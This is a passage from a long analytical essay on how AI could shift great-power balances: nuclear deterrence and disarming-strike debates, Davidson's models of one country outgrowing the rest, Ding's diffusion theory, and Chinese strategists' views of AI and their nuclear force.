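What Winter-Levy calls the "balance of nerves" decides Fearon's auction. When the United States presses Russia's leaders on something they care about enough, they can respond with moves that make nuclear escalation or an accident more likely.

Lalwani applied this to AI by imagining an adviser who tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. Such certainty would require the system to have identified every decoy and every piece of false information China had planted. The president might not believe the claim, and one who did would still have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested capability. Winter-Levy also told 80,000 Hours that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but are very unsure what losing an AI race would mean, so the danger of war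 should weigh more heavily with them.

The defender has a much easier job, since it only has to leave the attacker in doubt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list low-tech ways to do this, such as covering roads with nets, building decoys and making missile trucks drive faster. A state could do all of these even if its rival had better AI.

This argument is strongest for a planned attack in peacetime, when the president can always choose to wait. It is weaker in a crisis, when a government may strike first just to limit the damage.

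### Capabilities nobody can yet imagine

Fearon doubts that defining superintelligence is useful, because by hypothesis nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are discussing whether humans could lose control of superintelligence, a question on which Fearon says he has no considered view. But they are just as sceptical about predictions of what superintelligence could do to nuclear forces, and suggest that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

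The reply is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. It gives no reason to think that a disarming strike is likely, because gorillas could not have told which human inventions were possible. The comparison also supports Fearon in one way, since gorillas could not have checked a human's plan for mistakes. Similarly, a government could not check a superintelligence's claim to have found every enemy missile. It might still trust the claim if the system had already been right about many other things that people could not check at the time. Leaders' trust in AI may therefore matter as much as what AI can do.

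Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy compares how fast the leading state turns better AI into a military advantage with how fast its rival adapts. If the rival adapts more slowly, its deterrent will be weak at times, and it may not even notice. A state could use a new AI system to analyse satellite images and intercepted signals it was already collecting, and locate many more of its rival's weapons without building anything that others could see. A large network of underwater sensors or of interceptors in orbit would be much harder to hide.

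Some parts of a nuclear arsenal change very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine, which shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads usually take ten years. A state facing a rival's sudden breakthrough could not design new submarines in time. It would have to rely on quicker measures such as nets and decoys, and could do so only if it knew it needed them. The state that made the breakthrough would also be slow to use it, according to Winter-Levy, because its armed forces would have to test the new system and change their plans without provoking the rival into attacking first.

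### What the weaker state could still lose

A state may have to spend a lot to keep its deterrent, and the measures that protect its weapons can make an accident more likely. Missile trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a government that lets junior officers launch missiles has less control over their use. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike capability to be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Nuclear powers are already investing more in their forces and defences. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) mentions France's plan to enlarge its arsenal and the American missile defence programme, Golden Dome. Governments have reasons for these projects that have little to do with AI, but a scare over AI would lead them to invest still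 more.

Nuclear weapons also do not rule out smaller wars. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, although both countries have nuclear weapons. Ukraine, which has none, destroyed Russian strategic bombers with cheap drones in an operation called Spider's Web. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that Russia had long said a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response. Fearon's auction can explain why Ukraine took the risk, since it was fighting for its survival and Russia was not. But the attack also suggests that a state ahead in AI might get around the auction by wearing down a rival's nuclear forces with a series of conventional attacks, none of them serious enough to make nuclear retaliation believable.

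Fearon expects a lead in AI to be most useful against states without nuclear weapons, and in fights over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Exploiting drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. Fearon guesses that if both sides have advanced AI, defenders will gain more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Fear of hidden cyberattacks could also make both sides more cautious, since neither would know whether its own systems would work. But a state that could clear its own networks of intruders and disable its enemy's at the same time could have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

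A state that leads in AI could also put more pressure on a nuclear-armed rival over issues such as trade or influence in smaller countries. The rival could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a tariff. For issues that matter more to nuclear-armed states, Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda against them "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

Taiwan is the hardest case for this view. A nuclear crisis favours the side that cares more about the outcome, and nobody can be sure which side that is until both have started taking risks. China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States would be risking its own cities to defend it. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that a commitment to defend another place becomes less credible when that place's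 fate is not vital to the state making the commitment.

If China were ahead in AI, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion of Taiwan. The United States would then have to accept the loss of the island or raise the risk of nuclear war. If the United States were ahead, it might be able to sink the invasion fleet, and China would face a similar choice. Competition over AI also makes Taiwan more valuable to both sides because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. The more each side values Taiwan, the more nuclear risk it will accept. Fearon thinks the United States and its partners could reduce the danger by spreading their conventional missiles in the region across submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, as nuclear powers do with their nuclear weapons, so that an enemy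 would struggle to target them all at once.

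## The argument that economic growth and adoption will decide

AI could also change the balance of power without a war or the threat of one, by making one country's economy much larger than its rivals'. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress, thinks the country leading in AI might outgrow the rest of the world once it has AGI, so a modest lead could become an enormous one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects AI to be more like electricity, which took decades to raise productivity and helped most in the countries that used it most widely. On his view, having enough people who can put AI to use matters more than inventing the best AI.

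### How a lead in output could widen

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI could change this. At present, a country cannot use this year's output to create many more workers by next year. If AI and robots could do every job, a country could use its output to build more of them, and then use the extra output they produced to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth by much.

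Davidson models this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and Y(t) is its output after t years. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so when output doubles, the growth rate doubles too. Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries that don't trade with each other start with outputs of 30 and 20.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
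|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3% | 20 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.3% | 25 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 7.5% | 33 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 300 | 30% | 50 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 300% | 59 | 5.9% | 51 |

The follower reaches an output of 30 after about 17 years and stays that far behind the leader. As with a fixed lead in AI, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises because those 17 years bring more and more growth. In Davidson's own example, a country that starts 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth, and ends up 128 times as large if output starts doubling every two years.

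The gap between the leader's output and the follower's widens mostly in the later years. The equation gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible, so something would have to slow growth before then. If a shortage of energy or materials did so in year 20, the leader would have a little over twice the follower's output, and the follower could catch up once the leader stopped growing.

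The result also depends on how one measures an economy. The starting values of 30 and 20 are close to American and Chinese output in trillions of dollars at market exchange rates. Adjusted for prices in each country, China's output is larger, so China would be the leader under the same equation.

### Trade and the need for half the world's output

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy, so in Davidson's model the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. If the United States, which produces a quarter of the world's output, cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. In the example above, two followers that each start at 20 and trade freely would act as an economy of 40. After 20 years their combined output would be 200, while the leader's would be 75. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of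 world output to count on outgrowing everyone else.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that threshold. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8%. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, it would produce over 70% of world output. China would produce two thirds if it did the same. But Britain's rise is a poor guide to how fast this could happen, because most of that period came before the Industrial Revolution.

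The United States and its allies may already be just over the threshold of half of world output. Davidson estimates the United States' share at 25%, the European Union's at 15%, Japan's at 4%, Britain's at 3%, Canada's at 2% and Australia's at 1.5%, a total of 50.5%. If Japan alone kept trading freely with China, the bloc would lose its majority.

A bloc that cut off trade would also lose goods it cannot make. The United States would have to rediscover everything that the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and could then outgrow the others. If its economy were doubling every year, it would quickly make up the loss. It could also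 reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output, and a break cuts its output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to a half. The two sides then have equal output, and the leader has given up its majority.

### Copying

Davidson is most uncertain about whether other countries could keep up with the leader by copying its technology. The leader has to invent each new technology, but the others can buy it, take it apart or hire people who know how it works. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt methods that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies.

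Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to sell their technology abroad. An American company with AGI would have a huge supply of cheap mental work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use German factories to build advanced robots. Those robots, and the robots they go on to build, are then in Germany. The American government could forbid such sales, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

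Copying could still be too slow to help a rival. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, six months would bring as much progress as 50 years at the old pace. A rival whose human engineers needed two years to copy a product would end up with something long out of date. The rival could copy much faster if its own AI was only slightly worse than the leader's, or if the leader was willing to rent its AI out.

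A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson does not find this argument very convincing, because a common ideology could hold a group of countries together, and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

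Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A China-led bloc could do the same to them if China were ahead.

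Davidson leaves military force out of the analysis, and a poorer state with nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion. But a gap in wealth would affect the arms race over missile defence. Suppose both states spend the same share of their output on weapons, and it costs the leader $3.20 to counter each dollar the follower spends on missiles, as it would if stopping each missile took 32 of Pimpale's cheaper interceptors. In the table above, the leader could not afford this in year 20, when its economy is 2.25 times the size of the follower's, but could easily afford it in year 30, when its economy is six times the size.

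### The industrial explosion

Growth this fast would require machines that can build more machines with little human help. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how physical production might accelerate once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. They expect this industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion. An AI company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it has trained one, but a company that designed a perfect robot would need years to make millions of them.

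| Stage | What changes | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI instructs manual workers and reorganises firms | A one-off rise in physical output of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do the physical work, including building more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year, and then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on an atomic scale build almost anything that physics allows | Doubling in days or weeks |

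The first stage needs no new robots. Workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and tell them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of the average worker, and that better planning could triple the output of the average firm. Output would double again as office workers moved to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. Some of the gains may overlap, since the best firms produce more partly because they have better workers.

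The estimate that robots would take one year to double in number comes from two rough calculations. In the first, American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. If all of it went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one. In the second, a humanoid robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to about a year, mainly because someone also has to build the robot factories. Elsewhere in the same note they say "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

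Doublings would then get faster as manufacturers learned from experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, and they put the figure at three for the economy as a whole. With three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. After about six years, the number of robots would have doubled 18 times, a 260,000-fold increase, and the next doubling would take less than a week. With five instead of three, reaching that speed would take about ten years.

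Davidson and Hadshar use biology as a guide to the upper limit on how fast industry could grow. Fruit flies in good conditions can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. This is evidence that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves that quickly. It is much weaker evidence about industry, which would have to make computer chips, motors, mines and power stations to copy itself. If just one essential kind of equipment were slow to build, it would hold back everything else, and Davidson and Hadshar name this as a large uncertainty.

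### Losing the race to AGI and winning in production

How much a lead in AI is worth depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles. Suppose one country can start building robots with robots seven months before another. Seven months is Pimpale's estimate of the American lead over China in AI. If the number of robots doubles once a month, the leader will have 128 times as many as it would have had without the head start. If it doubles once a year, the leader will have only 1.5 times as many, and a rival that started with twice the factories would still be ahead.

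On Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. One plausible reason for such an advantage is that an authoritarian government can more easily order banks to lend, clear land for factories and ignore objections. China is the obvious candidate. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, it has more industrial robots installed than any other country, but its makers of humanoid robots still depend on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

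The economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu doubt that China could turn its factories into this kind of lead. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), they argue that China's system of economic governance keeps it in a cycle of weak demand, too much factory capacity and falling prices. This is a serious problem for companies that have to sell what they make. It would matter less to a government that was willing to pay for robots to build weapons or more robots, regardless of consumer demand.

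Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that a country with twice its rival's output could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure fits the historical record, in which output has doubled about every 30 years. But greater output implies a technological lead only if it comes from better technology, not from more people or more of the same factories. The American economy is nearly four doublings larger than Russia's, which would imply a lead of roughly a century, but American weapons are not that far ahead.

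A country that fell behind on Earth might try to compensate in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so in the long run most of the energy available to industry is elsewhere in the solar system. In his essay, Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming those resources before others caught up. In a November podcast from Forethought (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The United States would still have to produce something worth launching, and rivals could attack the launch sites.

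### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview in the South China Morning Post, Ding describes the competition that matters as a "diffusion marathon" that lasts for decades and has no finish line. Diffusion means the spread of a technology across firms, armed forces and countries, and Ding is mainly interested in how it spreads within each country. Ding thinks most American officials mistakenly see the competition as an "innovation sprint" to build AGI within a few years and gain a permanent lead.

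The theory applies to general-purpose technologies, which are useful in almost every industry. Such a technology raises productivity only after people have invented complementary technologies and changed how they work. Electricity did not noticeably raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo, partly because power stations needed inventions such as the steam turbine. In that time, other countries can learn about the original invention, so inventing it first gives little lasting advantage. The country that applies the technology in the most industries gains the most. This takes many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, and Ding thinks their number matters more than the quality of a few leading laboratories.

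Ding's theory differs from an older one, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries early and profiting while it has little competition. The older theory implies that the country with the best AI companies should gain the most, but under Ding's, that country could still lose to one that made better use of AI in farming, construction and health care.

Even a small difference in growth matters if it lasts long enough. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and wider use of AI lets one grow at 3% a year while the other grows at 2%. After 40 years, the first is about 48% larger. That is a major shift in the balance of power, but it takes four decades to reach the gap that Davidson's example starts with.

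### Britain, Germany and Japan

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions. In the first revolution, France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, install and repair machinery. British industries used machines more widely, and Britain became the most productive economy.

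In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and its scientists were better than America's. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. Ding attributes America's success to the machine tools that let its factories make interchangeable parts, and to the colleges and technical schools that trained many mechanical engineers to use the tools.

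Japan is a useful test case because its rise stopped short. By the 1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. The older theory would support that expectation. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, American universities trained more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

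The cases fit the theory well, but there are only three, and each has other possible explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and plentiful natural resources as well as engineers. Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990, and its economy might have stagnated even with more programmers. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that the book is about how technology helped Britain to lead if technology was the main cause, and does not try to explain everything about why Britain became a great power.

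### What Ding infers for China

Ding says a rising power has a "diffusion deficit" when it is good at inventing new technology but bad at spreading it. According to Ding's paper, quoted in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, such a country is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest. Ding's example in the interview is the Soviet Union, which was a leader in developing electrical technology but by 1970 had fallen behind the United States in using it.

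Ding places China in this group in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, citing Chinese businesses' slow adoption of earlier digital technologies, regulation, and a shortage of skilled people. If this is still true, China could match the best American models but gain less from AI than the United States does. But a diffusion deficit can shrink, and the Chinese government is trying to shrink it. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, describes a 2026 drive to use AI throughout the economy and society, and thinks it could bring both rapid growth and social unrest.

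The United States could still lose its lead under this theory. Ding told the South China Morning Post that the Trump administration is right to treat slow adoption as a bottleneck, but that its other policies have done far more harm than good to America's long-run ability to spread AI. Ding sees the administration's efforts on adoption as minor compared with that harm.

### AI as a normal technology

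The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Ding that adoption will be slow. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call a technology normal if people adopt and control it through familiar institutions, even if it transforms society as those two did.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Invention can progress very fast without speeding up diffusion. In a presentation of the same title, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would come "over decades" and advised governments to promote diffusion and make society more resilient.

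Their view is mainly about how AI will affect societies in general, and less than Ding's about which countries will gain. It also allows for more change than its name suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as accepting that AI could progress gradually to something like AGI over the next few decades, and argues that machines able to replace human thought would have no real precedent, not even the Industrial Revolution. If Narayanan does accept this, the view differs from Davidson's more on how long firms and governments will take to use AI than on what AI will eventually be able to do.

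### What would tell the accounts apart

Davidson and Ding disagree most on whether AI could do the work of the engineers who spread it. Electrification had to wait for people who could redesign factories. An AI that can do any engineering job could plan the new factory itself, train the staff and answer their questions. A country with few engineers might then adopt AI as fast as a country with many, and the advantage that decided Ding's three cases would matter much less. Other obstacles would remain, such as managers who do not want to change, laws that require a human to sign off, and buildings that take years to finish. Davidson and Hadshar agree that "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors" would affect the speed of even their first stage.

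The two accounts are closer on whether rivals can copy the leader's technology. Davidson's greatest doubt about his scenario is that they would, and Ding assumes that they usually do. If they can, the leader's inventions are available to everyone within a few years, and countries differ in how widely they use them. Strict export controls and secrecy are therefore central to Davidson's scenario. In Ding's, they are a distraction unless they stop a rival from getting enough chips to run AI throughout its economy.

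| What to watch | If one country is outgrowing the rest | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the leading economy | Rises from year to year, until output doubles every couple of years or faster | Rises modestly and stays higher for decades |
| Output per manual worker | Rises severalfold within a few years of AI that can do most office work | Rises slowly, and at different times in different industries |
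| Time for the world's robots to double | Falls from six years to about one, and keeps falling | Falls gradually, at a pace set by costs, training and regulation |
| Which country gains most | The one with the largest trading bloc that can also prevent copying | The one whose ordinary firms use AI most, even if others invented it |

National growth rates will probably be the last of these measures to show who is right. In the worked example, the leader grows at 4.3% after ten years, which an economist could easily attribute to an ordinary boom. Output per manual worker should change much earlier, because the first stage of an industrial explosion needs only AI and cheap sensors. If, five years after AI became able to do most office work, builders and factory workers were still producing about as much as before, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a tenfold gain would look far too high, or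 at least far too early. If their output per worker had tripled, Ding's comparison with electricity would look wrong.

Surveys of how many people use AI are less helpful, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes counts the same as someone who has automated a warehouse. According to China Innovation Watch (2026), 54.6% of people in the United States and 42.8% in China used generative AI at the end of 2025. The same source reports that the use of AI in Chinese industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year, but many of these firms have probably bought one AI tool and use it for a few tasks. If nearly half of Chinese industry had reorganised its work around AI in that time, adoption would be far faster than for any earlier general-purpose technology, which would be strong evidence against the idea that diffusion takes decades.

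A better measure would be how much output rises at small and medium-sized firms after they adopt AI, compared with similar firms that have not. Ding's own test is whether breakthroughs from leading laboratories reach businesses in places like Iowa and the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

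## How Chinese strategists see AI and their nuclear force

American and European writers have made most of the arguments so far. Chinese experts write less about superintelligence or runaway growth. On nuclear weapons, they worry mainly that the United States could use AI to find and destroy Chinese missiles before China could fire them. China is more exposed to this than Russia because it has far fewer warheads and has promised never to use them first.

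### No first use and the small force

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. India is the only other country with a no-first-use policy, and it attaches conditions, according to *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Chinese government repeated its pledge in a white paper in November 2025. It also said it would keep its nuclear capabilities at the minimum that national security requires, Liang (2026) reported in *Arms Control Today*. Outsiders cannot verify the pledge, and a government might break it in a war it was losing. But China's practice of storing warheads apart from their missiles fits a plan to retaliate much better than one to strike first.

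The force was small because Chinese leaders thought a few bombs would be enough. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Hui Zhang reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By that standard, China needed only to be sure that a few warheads would survive an attack and reach the enemy's cities. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros call this policy assured retaliation.

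Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main threat. After border clashes in 1969, that was the Soviet Union. Once its force could hit Soviet cities in the 1980s, China stopped enlarging it and stopped producing bomb material. This left China with almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which mattered little while the two countries were close to being allies. Even in 2019, most Chinese warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

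### What has changed since 2020

China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020 and deployed new missiles on trucks and submarines. In July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. According to Liang, American intelligence agencies believe about a third of the new silos contain missiles.

The silos are visible to satellites, but they give an attacker many more targets. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, it would use 640, more than a third of all the warheads it has deployed. If it knew which third of the silos were loaded, it would need only about 210 warheads. An AI system that could tell loaded silos from empty ones, perhaps by studying the movements of trucks and crews, would be valuable to an attacker even if it found no new silos.

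China is also building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning. It could then fire its silo missiles before an attack destroyed them, but only if they already had warheads on them. China would therefore have to end its old practice of storing warheads separately from missiles in at least part of the force. Launch on warning could also conflict with China's no-first-use policy, because China would be firing before any enemy warhead had exploded. It could reasonably call this retaliation if an attack was really on its way, but if the warning was false, it would have used nuclear weapons first.

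### The New York Times review

Chinese researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry. Stanciuc summarises a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers, which Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of the New York Times, published in the newspaper on 23 November 2026. Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials.

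Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Times that these risks are a major consideration in Chinese strategy. As the Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, Sun says China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Pimpale describes a similar plan from the attacker's side, although Sun does not suggest that AI would make the weapons much cheaper.

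Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing made the claim that attracted the most attention. They wrote that the United States could cut the time its nuclear decision-making takes from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less by using AI and other technologies. UDN calls this a hypothetical scenario.

Faster American decisions would threaten China mostly when its missiles are exposed for a short time. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that China fears an immediate strike on any weapon that leaves its hiding place or starts to move. Speed matters less in a planned surprise attack, which a president could consider for weeks.

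Suppose a missile truck drives away at 40 kilometres an hour after a satellite detects it, and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If American leaders spend 20 minutes deciding, the truck could be up to 33 kilometres away when the missile lands. If they spend 90 seconds, it could be up to 21 kilometres away. The faster decision shrinks the area the truck might be in by about 60%, to about 1,400 square kilometres. Even then, to destroy the truck, the United States would have to keep tracking it and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

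The review is good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but not of what AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), a news site in Benin, points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

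The fear could have consequences even if it is exaggerated. According to the Times, it may make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

### Disagreement among Chinese experts

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI threatens the country's missiles. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published in 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a debate that has gone on for several years.

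Much of what Chinese strategists write about AI and their nuclear force concerns non-nuclear weapons. A 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that drone swarms could get through several layers of air defence and destroy missile launchers, command posts and early warning systems. This would be a particular problem for China because it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. If the United States destroyed most of its missiles with conventional weapons, China would have to break that pledge or accept the loss.

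Sceptics argued in a Chinese journal in 2020 that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy reinforced silos and do not fly as far as ballistic missiles. They added that drones would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. These objections are mainly about range, explosive power and geography, so the enormous improvements in AI since 2020 do not overcome them by themselves.

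Chinese writers also disagree about how AI will affect submarines. China has six missile submarines in service and the United States has 14. A researcher at the University of International Relations in Beijing attributes Chinese interest in AI and submarine detection partly to China's submarines being fewer and performing worse than those of other nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones could wait for submarines at the narrow passages they must use, and then follow them. Other Chinese writers doubt that any navy could deploy enough drones to cover the necessary area. Some also see an opportunity for China, which could use the same drones against American submarines.

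Chinese experts also worry about cyberattacks. Analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in 2021 that an AI-enabled attack could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that the victim would not know who was responsible, which would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Other experts recommend backup networks and a layout that is harder for outsiders to map, neither of which requires China to have AI as good as America's.

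### How much of the build-up is about AI

The timing shows that AI was not the original reason for the build-up. Zhang dates the decision on its scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, after Chinese leaders had come to see the United States as their main adversary. China had completed the warhead designs even earlier, before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. Zhang thinks the main motive was concern that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could prevent China from retaliating. AI could make both more effective, which gives China a new reason to continue the build-up.

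| Change in China's force | Main reason apart from AI | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 320 silos | Making a disarming strike harder | AI might reveal which silos are loaded |
| More capable submarines | Keeping some missiles away from attacks on land | Chinese writers disagree about whether AI-guided drones could track them |
| Early warning and launch on warning | Firing before an attack can destroy the missiles | Chinese researchers want AI to sort sensor data and filter out false alarms |
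| Missiles that can evade defences | American missile defence | Researchers are studying AI to help missiles get past interceptors |

Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), gives a more political explanation. Chinese experts had worried for decades about American missile defences and precision weapons, and had recommended gradual modernisation, yet for most of that time China did not greatly enlarge its force, so those worries alone cannot explain the sudden growth. Zhao thinks the leaders' judgement of their political situation changed as disputes with Western countries grew, and they came to believe that a larger arsenal would help persuade those countries to accept China's rise.

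Xi's own words fit both explanations, the pursuit of status and preparation for war with the United States. In December 2012, less than three weeks after taking power, he told the generals in charge of China's missiles that their force was a "pillar of our status as a great power", according to an internal summary reported by The Japan Times (2024). He also told them to prepare for military intervention by a powerful enemy.

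In a later study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Zhao describes a wider disagreement among experts over whether China is responding to American weapons or has adopted a more aggressive strategy. In *Raising the Minimum* (2022), Lyle Goldstein takes the first position at least in part, naming worsening relations, American missile defence and American nuclear doctrine as causes. Goldstein does not believe China is trying to have more warheads than the United States. The American missile defence project Golden Dome has since given China another reason to expand its arsenal, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that the project could fuel a new arms race.

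If Zhang is right, the size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on what the United States builds, and American progress in using AI to find missiles would probably lead to more Chinese warheads. If Zhao is right, China's leaders also want the political effect of a large arsenal, so they might keep expanding theirs even if AI turned out to be useless for finding missiles.

### Intelligentized warfare

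The PLA divides its modernisation into mechanisation (acquiring machines such as tanks and aircraft), informatisation (linking them through networks) and intelligentisation (using AI throughout the force). It calls the kind of war it expects after the last of these changes "intelligentized warfare". Jacob Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told an American congressional commission that Chinese scholars see modern war as a confrontation between whole systems of weapons, in which the winner destroys the other side's weapons as a system.

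American ships, aircraft and satellites are powerful partly because they share information, but this also makes them depend on each other. Instead of sinking an aircraft carrier, China could disable the satellites and data links that help the carrier find targets. The PLA calls its developing concept for such attacks "multidomain precision warfare", and AI could help it choose which links to attack. Chinese fears about AI and nuclear weapons are partly fears of a similar attack on China, because an enemy that understood its network of sensors, commanders and launchers well enough could disable its nuclear force without destroying every missile.

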